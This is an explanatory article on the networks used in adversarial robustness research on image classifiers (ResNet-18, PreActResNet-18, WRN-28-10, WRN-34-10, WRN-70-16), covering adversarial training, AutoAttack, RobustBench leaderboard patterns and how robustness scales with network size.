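# Standard Network Architectures in Robustness Research on Image Classifiers

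## What are the standard networks, and how is their robustness measured?

Most robustness experiments on image classifiers use one of five neural networks: ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18, or the wide residual networks WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 and WRN-70-16. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". These networks rarely misclassify ordinary photographs, but they are easily fooled by deliberate alterations, even ones a person would not notice. Special training partly corrects this weakness. How much it helps depends on both the network and the training method, so a result from one network may not hold for another.

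The photographs usually come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes. The 2012 version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Networks typically take in 224 by 224 crops of these images, which have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

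### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let $y$ be the correct class and $\Delta$ the set of changes open to an attacker. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call a change $\delta$ a successful adversarial perturbation if

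$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $f(\cdot)_c$ is the score for class $c$. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. The set $\Delta$ usually contains every change whose size $\|\delta\|_p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Under the l-infinity norm ($p=\infty$), size means the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the l-2 norm, size means the Euclidean length of the whole change. The customary budgets are 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l-2) on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 (l-infinity) on ImageNet. Researchers settled on values small enough that the true class of the picture should stay the same.

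Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in $\Delta$. Researchers cannot compute this share exactly for networks of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. They therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors, and a badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Certified methods prove a lower limit, which is often far below the true value.

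A network with high clean accuracy can have zero robust accuracy. A WRN-28-10 with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% under attack at 8/255, according to the leaderboard tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* software.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at each step and fits the network to the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work has kept, a minimum over a maximum:

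$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that distribution, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes (the $\Delta$ above). The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. Training is the outer minimum, which looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even under these worst changes.

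Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The function sgn keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ then clips the image back into the budget around the original $x$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and tested with 20 steps. Their wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy.

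Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, states that for smooth functions the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image also gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because these neural networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments to support training on PGD's output. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered closely with no extreme outliers. Adversarial training is slower than standard training because every training step contains several attack steps. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

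Their paper introduced TRADES, the main alternative loss. It rests on a simple identity:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

$R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of images on which an attacker can produce a wrong answer, and $R_{\text{nat}}$ the share that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary, where the answer switches to another class. TRADES replaces the two errors on the right with differentiable losses and puts a weight on the second:

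$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big].$$

The attacked image is $x'$, and $L$ is now a loss between two outputs, or between an output and a label. The penalty compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with its prediction on the clean one, not with the label. Many papers, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), write the penalty as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, with a weight β in place of $1/\lambda$. The attack cannot start from the clean image, because the two predictions are identical there and the gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise.

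The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. They used WRN-34-10 for the comparison with earlier defences. With $1/\lambda=6$, it reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

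### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Figures like these depend on how well somebody tuned the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

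$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network gives the right class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0. Both parts of the sum are then so small that they round to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The network's predictions don't change, so its real robustness stays the same, but its measured robustness goes up.

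AutoAttack, their remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two of them are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls and then restart from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form, aimed at one chosen wrong class at a time, of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $m$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores of all. Any constant factor in the scores cancels out of the fraction. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients at all and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

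Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Models trained with plain adversarial training lost only about three points, with the model of Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was from 66.9% to 26.93%. A difference of two or three points between papers that used different attacks therefore means very little, and comparisons between architectures need to use the same attack.

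RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the common test. Its maintainers rerun each evaluation, list the model's architecture, and also report any lower robust accuracy found by another attack. They exclude three kinds of model for which no standard attack works reliably: models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The exclusions make the ranking more dependable but also narrower, as Croce and colleagues concede. Researchers most often report results on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). In May 2026, a WRN-94-16 led the table for that task, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

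### Residual blocks

All the standard networks are stacks of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer of 3-by-3 filters with $a$ input channels and $b$ output channels has $9ab$ weights. Before 2015, adding layers beyond a certain depth increased a network's error even on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found this puzzling, since a deeper network could always copy a shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training evidently failed to find that solution.

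They made it easy to find. A residual block computes

$$x + F(x),$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ a short stack of convolutions. A shortcut carries $x$ past the convolutions and adds it to their output. To pass its input through unchanged, the block only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network without shortcuts had a higher error than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With shortcuts the order reversed, 25.03% against 27.88%.

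The basic block puts two 3-by-3 convolutions in $F$. The bottleneck block puts one 3-by-3 convolution between two 1-by-1 convolutions, the first of which reduces the number of channels and the second of which restores it. This design saves weights. A basic block with 16 channels has 4,608 weights, and a bottleneck block that narrows 64 channels to 16 and widens them again has 4,352, so the bottleneck block has an additional layer and a wider main path with about the same number of weights.

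Between convolutions sit two further operations: batch normalisation, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, and an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the 2015 block they follow each convolution, and the final ReLU comes after the addition, where it also cuts into the signal on the shortcut. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved both operations in front of each convolution, inside $F$. This is pre-activation. Nothing now interrupts the main path, and the input $x_L$ of any later block is the input $x_l$ of an earlier one plus everything that the blocks between them have added:

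$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i).$$

The training signal travels back along the same path without weakening. Pre-activation improves clean accuracy more in deeper networks. It cut the CIFAR-10 error of a 110-layer network from 6.61% to 6.37%, and that of the 1,001-layer ResNet-1001 from 7.61% to 4.92%. These results don't show whether the order of operations also affects robustness.

### Names that look alike

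A residual network arranges its blocks in stages. The resolution stays the same within a stage, then halves at the next stage while the number of channels doubles. The number in a network's name gives only its depth, which causes confusion on CIFAR-10 because two families share the name ResNet.

The 2015 paper introduced a family of thin ResNets designed for CIFAR. These networks have three stages, with 16, 32 and 64 channels. Each stage has $n$ basic blocks of two convolutions, so with the initial convolution and the final classifying layer, the depth is $6n+2$. The family includes ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-110, which have only 0.27, 0.46 and 1.7 million parameters, respectively.

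ResNet-18 comes from the ImageNet family in the same paper. It has four stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, with two basic blocks in each. The original begins with a 7-by-7 convolution and a pooling layer that together shrink the image fourfold in each direction. On a CIFAR image, this would leave 8 by 8 positions for the first stage and only one for the last. CIFAR versions, such as OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.resnet_cifar*, therefore use a 3-by-3 first convolution that keeps the full resolution and omit the pooling layer. The four stages then work at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. The adapted ResNet-18 has about forty times as many parameters as ResNet-20. PreActResNet-18 has the same stages and widths but uses pre-activation blocks, and RobustBench lists it as a separate architecture.

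The WRN names carry two numbers, depth and width. RobustBench spells them out, as in WideResNet-28-10.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Channels per stage | Blocks per stage | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16, 32, 64 | 3 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-110 | 16, 32, 64 | 18 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18 (adapted) | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 2 | 11.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 2 | 11.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 160, 320, 640 | 4 | 36.5 |
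| WRN-34-10 | 160, 320, 640 | 5 | 46.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 11 | 266.8 |

### Wide residual networks

By 2016 residual networks had grown to a thousand layers, and improving accuracy by a fraction of a percent required nearly doubling the depth. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) suspected that many layers did little, because the shortcut that makes deep networks trainable also lets the training signal bypass a block, and nothing forces the block to learn anything useful. They kept the three stages of the thin CIFAR family, with pre-activation basic blocks, and multiplied their channel counts by a widening factor $k$, giving $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels. Only the first convolution stays at 16 channels.

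In the name WRN-n-k, $n$ counts the convolutional layers. With $N$ blocks per stage,

$$n = 6N + 4,$$

that is, two convolutions in each of $3N$ blocks, the first convolution, and a 1-by-1 convolution on the shortcut at the entrance to each of the three stages, where the number of channels changes. So WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage. The thin family's convention counts the classifying layer and leaves out the shortcuts, and ResNet-20 would be WRN-22-1 by the newer rule. Mądry and colleagues gave their wide network no such name. They described five residual units with 160, 320 and 640 filters, which Zhang and colleagues identify as WRN-34-10. The formula does not cover ImageNet models such as WRN-50-2, a ResNet-50 with bottleneck blocks whose 3-by-3 layers are twice as wide.

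Zagoruyko and Komodakis aimed to improve clean accuracy and training speed. At the same batch size, WRN-28-10 (36.5 million parameters) had a CIFAR-10 error of 4.00%, compared with 4.92% for ResNet-1001 (10.2 million). WRN-28-10 also trained 1.6 times faster, because graphics processors handle a few large parallel operations much better than a long sequence of small ones. WRN-40-4 (8.9 million parameters) is a fairer comparison because it is closer in size to ResNet-1001. It had an error of 4.53% and trained eight times faster than ResNet-1001.

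Depth still helped up to a point. In a separate series with different image preprocessing, which raises all the errors a little, WRN-28-10 had an error of 4.17%, while WRN-40-8, almost equal in size at 35.7 million parameters, had 4.66%. WRN-22-8 did better than WRN-40-8 with half the parameters (4.38%). More width did not always help either, as WRN-28-12 had 4.33%. WRN-28-10 was the best of the ten shapes in that series on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. The paper did not test attacked images, so researchers who later adopted the design for robustness work had no evidence from it that the same shape would suit them.

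### WRN-28-10 stage by stage

A parameter count is a poor guide to where a network's capacity sits or how much compute it needs to run. WRN-28-10 is a good example. In the first stage, the first block increases the channels from 16 to 160. Its two convolutions have $9\cdot16\cdot160 = 23{,}040$ and $9\cdot160\cdot160 = 230{,}400$ weights, and its shortcut has $16\cdot160 = 2{,}560$. The other three blocks contain six more convolutions of 230,400 weights each, which brings the stage to 1,638,400 weights. The other stages follow the same pattern with 320 and 640 channels.

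The amount of computation is the number of weights multiplied by the number of positions at which the network applies them. There are 1,024 positions on a 32-by-32 grid, 256 on a 16-by-16 grid and 64 on an 8-by-8 grid.

| Stage | Channels | Resolution | Weights | Share of all parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 32 × 32 | 1,638,400 | 4.5% | 1.68 billion |
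| 2 | 320 | 16 × 16 | 6,963,200 | 19.1% | 1.78 billion |
| 3 | 640 | 8 × 8 | 27,852,800 | 76.4% | 1.78 billion |

The first convolution, the normalisation layers and the classifier add only about 25,000 parameters, for a total of 36.48 million. The last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters, but all three stages need nearly the same amount of computation. Each new stage doubles the channels, which quadruples the weights in a layer, but it also halves the resolution in both directions, so those weights are applied at a quarter as many positions. The first stage needs slightly less computation only because its first block starts from 16 channels.

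Adding one ordinary block to this network adds 7.4 million parameters if it goes in the last stage but only 0.46 million if it goes in the first. In either stage, the block adds 0.47 billion multiplications per image. Two modified networks can therefore match in computation but differ widely in parameters, or the reverse, so which stage appears best to enlarge may depend on whether a comparison holds computation or parameters fixed.

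## Why did these networks become the default?

Robustness researchers adopted wide residual networks after 2017, when Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better in a wide network than in a thin one, and published the wide network's code and weights. Later groups kept the design, apparently to compare their results with earlier ones, and used smaller networks when experiments had to be quick. Authors state some of these reasons, and the others are inferred from their code and the models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

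### The capacity experiment

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason why robust classification should need more capacity. Standard training treats each image as a point and has to separate the points of different classes, while adversarial training has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around those points. A straight line may pass between two groups of points and still cut through many of the boxes, so the robust boundary can be much more complicated.

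"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether robustness needs extra capacity on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The experiment started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained on PGD attacks gave every image the same class, although standard training could make the same networks accurate. This is the paper's clearest evidence that robustness needs extra capacity, but it comes from networks far smaller than any of the standard ones.

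On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two networks. The simple one was a thin ResNet with five blocks per stage. The wide one had ten times as many channels in each stage and therefore about a hundred times as many parameters (46 million against 0.46 million). They trained each network in three ways: on unmodified images, on PGD attacks, and on attacks by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget. An appendix to the first version of the paper gives the fullest results, listing both networks under every attack.

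| Training | Test images | Simple | Wide | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 92.7% | 95.2% | +2.5 |
| Standard | PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% | +2.7 |
| FGSM | Clean | 87.4% | 90.3% | +2.9 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 90.9% | 95.1% | +4.2 |
| FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| PGD | Clean | 79.4% | 87.3% | +7.9 |
| PGD | FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% | +4.4 |
| PGD | PGD, 7 steps | 47.1% | 50.0% | +2.9 |
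| PGD | PGD, 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% | +2.1 |

With PGD training, the wide network had 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the simple one but only 2.1 points more robust accuracy, and its advantage shrank steadily as the test attack grew stronger. The extra capacity therefore mainly reduced the clean accuracy lost by switching from standard to PGD training, which was 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. It did not make up for a weak attack in training, since both networks had zero robust accuracy after FGSM training.

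The training loss changed far more than the test results. After PGD training, the average loss on the attacked training images was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class. The wide network thus fitted these images almost perfectly, yet it still failed on more than half of the attacked test images. This suggests that its main remaining limit was overfitting rather than a lack of capacity. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless expected larger networks to bring further improvement, and recommended training robust classifiers with sufficient capacity and the strongest possible attack.

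The experiment supports that advice better than it supports any particular network. It changed only the width, so it cannot show whether added depth would have done as well, and it included no intermediate size. The paper also gives only one figure per network, with no spread across training runs, which matters because the gain is only 2.1 points. The group later published a trained model of the same wide design, and its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 47.04%, 1.2 points above the paper's figure.

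### A public challenge and its code

That model came from a contest that opened in July 2017. In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published their training code and the architecture of the wide network, kept the trained weights secret, and invited other researchers to submit attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The best attack on the first leaderboard reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. In December they released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access to the model. By August 2018, the model's accuracy under the best attack on that leaderboard had fallen from 47.04% to 44.71%.

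Madry and colleagues said they hoped later work on defences would use a format similar to their contest's, so that results would be easier to reproduce and compare. They did not ask anyone to keep the same network, but their release made that easy.

They described the network as derived from the "w32-10 wide" variant in a public TensorFlow repository, so some later papers call it WRN-32-10 and others WRN-34-10. The code for *Friendly Adversarial Training*, a training method that uses milder attacks, contains both versions and settles whether they differ. For the 32-layer version, named after Mądry, it calculates the number of blocks per stage as

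$$N = \frac{32-2}{6} = 5,$$

and for the 34-layer version as

$$N = \frac{34-4}{6} = 5.$$

The channel counts (16, 160, 320 and 640), the blocks and the order of operations are also identical. The two names describe the same layout under different conventions for counting layers.

The 34-layer version in this code contains a leftover second copy of the first stage, which the program creates but never runs. The copy adds about 2.1 million unused weights, so a parameter count gives 48.3 million instead of 46.2 million. Where the number of channels changes, the TensorFlow original pads the shortcut with zeros, while the later versions use a 1-by-1 convolution. The three convolutions together hold only about 0.26 million weights.

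TRADES adopted the network in 2019 under the name WRN-34-10, which soon became its usual name. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) lists both the TRADES model and the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues under that name. The TRADES code page, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, follows the format of the earlier contest, with a script that trains WRN-34-10, a trained model to download and a leaderboard for attacks on that model. To use the new loss, researchers only had to replace one line of an ordinary training program.

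These two released models gave attack designers a fixed target. On the TRADES leaderboard, the accuracy of the same weights fell from 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD to 53.44% under FAB, which Croce submitted in June 2019. It then fell to 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.92% under an attack from December 2020. FAB is also part of AutoAttack, so the standard attack and the standard network share some history, but these results don't show that AutoAttack is weaker on other architectures.

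Small conventions also spread with the code. Zhang and colleagues rounded the budget of 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. RobustBench flags seven of its CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES, for using this value, and it is also the default in *Friendly Adversarial Training*. Some authors may have rounded the number independently, but *Friendly Adversarial Training* credits the TRADES repository for the loss in its code comments and describes one set of test attacks as "the same as TRADES". Its scripts that build on TRADES use the 34-layer name by default, while its script for plain adversarial training uses the 32-layer name. The comments give no reason for matching the evaluation. The most likely reason is to make the results comparable with those of TRADES, which would also explain why the network was kept.

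### WRN-28-10 and additional training images

WRN-28-10 has one fewer block per stage than WRN-34-10. It became the usual choice in a different line of research, which adds training images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used it with additional unlabelled photographs to reach 59.53% robust accuracy, according to RobustBench. Two other papers from that year, one on unlabelled images and one on pre-training with another dataset, also used WRN-28-10.

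The division has lasted. In the 2 April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, 17 of the 21 entries with WRN-28-10 or a variant of it used additional real or synthetic images, but only 2 of the 22 entries with WRN-34-10 did. Some papers use WRN-28-10 with additional images and WRN-34-10 without them. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) has a WRN-28-10 entry with additional images (60.04%) and a WRN-34-10 entry without them (56.17%). *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) has a WRN-28-10 entry with 20 million synthetic images (67.73%) and a WRN-34-10 entry with none (57.09%).

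There is no apparent technical reason for this pattern, since more data would, if anything, suit the larger network. The most likely explanation is that researchers choose the network used in the results they want to beat, and those results differ between the two data settings. A reader who compares the two networks on the leaderboard without accounting for the difference in data would wrongly conclude that the smaller one is more robust.

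### The cost of attacks in training

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes eleven pairs of passes per image, ten for the attack and one to update the weights, compared with one pair in standard training. Larger networks need more multiplications in each pass, so the extra passes add more computation.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Multiplications per image (billions) | Relative to ResNet-18 |
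|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (adapted) | 0.56 | 1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 | 9 |
| WRN-34-10 | 6.7 | 12 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 | 70 |

PreActResNet-18 needs almost the same amount of computation as ResNet-18. One pass through the training set with a ten-step attack takes about 130 times as much computation on WRN-34-10 as a pass of standard training on ResNet-18, and about 770 times as much on WRN-70-16. Running times do not follow these ratios exactly because graphics processors handle wide layers efficiently.

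In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) write that the computation needed for adversarial training hindered the whole field by making larger networks impractical and keeping researchers from trying out new ideas quickly. They replaced the PGD attack in training with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. This let them train a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy against PGD in 6 minutes, compared with a reported 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' model. RobustBench lists the 6-minute model's network as PreActResNet-18.

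The single-step attack explains only a small part of that difference. Wong and colleagues give a more detailed comparison, in which a single-step run took 12 minutes and reached 46.06% robust accuracy, while the original PGD training took 4,966 minutes and reached 45.80%. They also ran seven-step PGD training with their own smaller network and accelerated settings, including a shorter schedule and lower numerical precision. That took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. The network and settings together account for a speed-up of about 72 times, and the switch from PGD to a single step for less than 6. The comparison does not separate the effect of the smaller network from that of the other changes, but it shows that PGD training on a small network had become practical, at about an hour per run.

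Small networks take less compute to train, so researchers can try more settings on them. In the logs in *robust overfitting*, the code for *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the tests of different starting learning rates and of a separate validation set used a PreActResNet, while wide residual networks appear in a series that varies the width. The model that RobustBench lists from this paper is a WRN-34-20, which has about four times as many parameters as a WRN-34-10. The researchers used the small network for exploration and the large one for the headline result. This division is sensible because large networks take so much compute, but settings tuned on the small network are then used on the large one without being tested there.

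Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved to larger networks despite the extra compute required. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced WRN-70-16 to the leaderboard, with 65.87% robust accuracy with additional images and 57.14% without. Two further DeepMind papers in 2021 reported results on WRN-70-16, WRN-28-10 and PreActResNet-18. Other groups then used WRN-70-16 to compete for the top of the leaderboard. The 2017 argument for capacity probably motivated the move to this size, since there is little other reason to use a network that takes 70 times as much compute to run as a ResNet-18.

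### Architectures on the leaderboard

The April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table has 98 entries for robust models on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, excluding the one model with standard training. The count below assigns each variant or ensemble to the wide residual network it contains.

| Architecture | Entries |
|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 22 |
| WRN-28-10 | 21 |
| WRN-70-16 | 13 |
| WRN-34-20 | 7 |
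| Other wide residual networks | 11 |
| ResNet-18 | 7 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 6 |
| Transformers (XCiT) | 3 |
| All others | 8 |

Wide residual networks make up 74 entries, about three quarters of the total, and fill the first 21 places. The best PreActResNet-18 ranks 37th with 58.50% robust accuracy, and the best transformer ranks 44th with 57.58%. The eight remaining models include two ResNet-50s, a DenseNet and three of the thin CIFAR ResNets.

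These shares describe a collection of published models, not a random sample of research. One paper can supply several entries, and the three DeepMind papers together supply 12. Ranking by robust accuracy also favors large networks, so the table probably understates how much work researchers do on ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18. All 14 entries from 2023 and 2024, the latest years in the table, use a wide residual network, so the preference had not weakened by then, even though the table already included transformers from 2022.

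Released weights reinforce the preference. Three of the first 16 entries modify a model that another group already trained. Two insert a new operation into a finished network, and the third adds a component to a WRN-70-16 from DeepMind. Adversarial training at this scale takes so much compute that few groups would repeat it just to change the architecture. The strongest available weights are for wide residual networks, so anyone who starts from them uses that architecture too.

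### Benefits and risks of a shared network

A common network lets researchers attribute a difference in robustness to the training method. The eight CIFAR-10 defences in Dong's benchmark used six different kinds of network, including a five-layer convolutional network, a VGG (an older design without shortcuts) and a group of three ResNet-110s. If one of these defences does better than another, the network may be the reason. The two that share WRN-34-10 allow a cleaner comparison, and under AutoAttack TRADES is 9 points ahead of the model of Mądry and colleagues (53.08% against 44.04%). But the two groups also used different attack settings and training schedules, which would need to be held fixed too.

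The benefit lasts only as long as the network stays the same. Huang (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, traces progress through better training from those two results to 53.42% with early stopping, 57.20% in the DeepMind paper of 2020 and 60.07% with improved data augmentation. But RobustBench lists the early-stopping model as WRN-34-20 and the 57.20% model as WRN-70-16. Early stopping gained 0.34 points over TRADES on a network with four times as many parameters, so the gain is weak evidence of which method is better. The DeepMind paper also reports 56.82% on WRN-34-20, so most of its gain over early stopping does come from training.

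Repeated use of one network and one test set can also make a method look better than it is. Seven methods on the leaderboard that use WRN-34-10 without additional images score between 56.17% and 58.04%. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each figure a standard error of about half a percentage point, and variation between training runs adds to this. Researchers who try many settings and report the best one can easily gain half a point without having found a better method. Their settings may also suit the width, depth and normalisation of WRN-34-10 but not those of another network.

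A few methods appear on the leaderboard with two networks, which allows a rough check of whether a lead on one network holds on another. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) leads *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) by 1.42 points on ResNet-18 (52.48% against 51.06%) but trails it by 0.23 points on WRN-34-10 (57.81% against 58.04%). The second difference is too small to establish a reversal, but the clear lead on ResNet-18 does not hold on WRN-34-10. For another pair of methods, one using data filtering and the other distillation, the lead hardly changes between WRN-34-10 (0.36 points) and WRN-34-20 (0.38 points), perhaps because those networks differ only in width.

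Two pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a ranking of methods is more likely to stay the same when researchers switch between similar networks than when they switch from a small network to a large one. The evidence for a method is therefore stronger if it leads on both ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 than if it leads by half a point on WRN-34-10 alone.

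## How much robustness does a larger network buy?

WRN-70-16 has seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is usually between one and three and a half points higher. The gain tends to be smallest when researchers train on the original 50,000 images alone, and larger when they add synthetic ones. Better training methods have often improved robust accuracy as much without changing the network's size.

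### One method on several networks

The simplest evidence comes from training networks of different sizes with the same method. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), using 100 million synthetic images. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step, on the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled its output with a non-robust classifier. They then adversarially trained the networks on a mixture of original and synthetic images.

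The table below adds four methods that RobustBench lists with at least two of the same three networks. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) each used one million synthetic images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used additional photographs instead.

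| Method | Extra images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1 million synthetic | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| *Helper-based Adversarial Training* | 1 million synthetic | 57.09% | 60.97% | – |
| *Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* | 1 million synthetic | – | 61.04% | 63.35% |
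| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |

The larger network scores higher in every row, but each further gain takes more computation. Moving from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 adds four to five points and takes about nine times the computation. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds two to three and a half points and multiplies the computation by another seven and a half.

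In the first row, clean accuracy hardly changes with size (87.35%, 87.50% and 88.74%), while robust accuracy rises by 7.6 points. In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, by contrast, the wide network gained far more clean accuracy than robust accuracy. The amount of data is a likely reason for the difference. Their wide network could fit 50,000 attacked images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, but no network of this size can memorise 100 million images when it trains on each about once.

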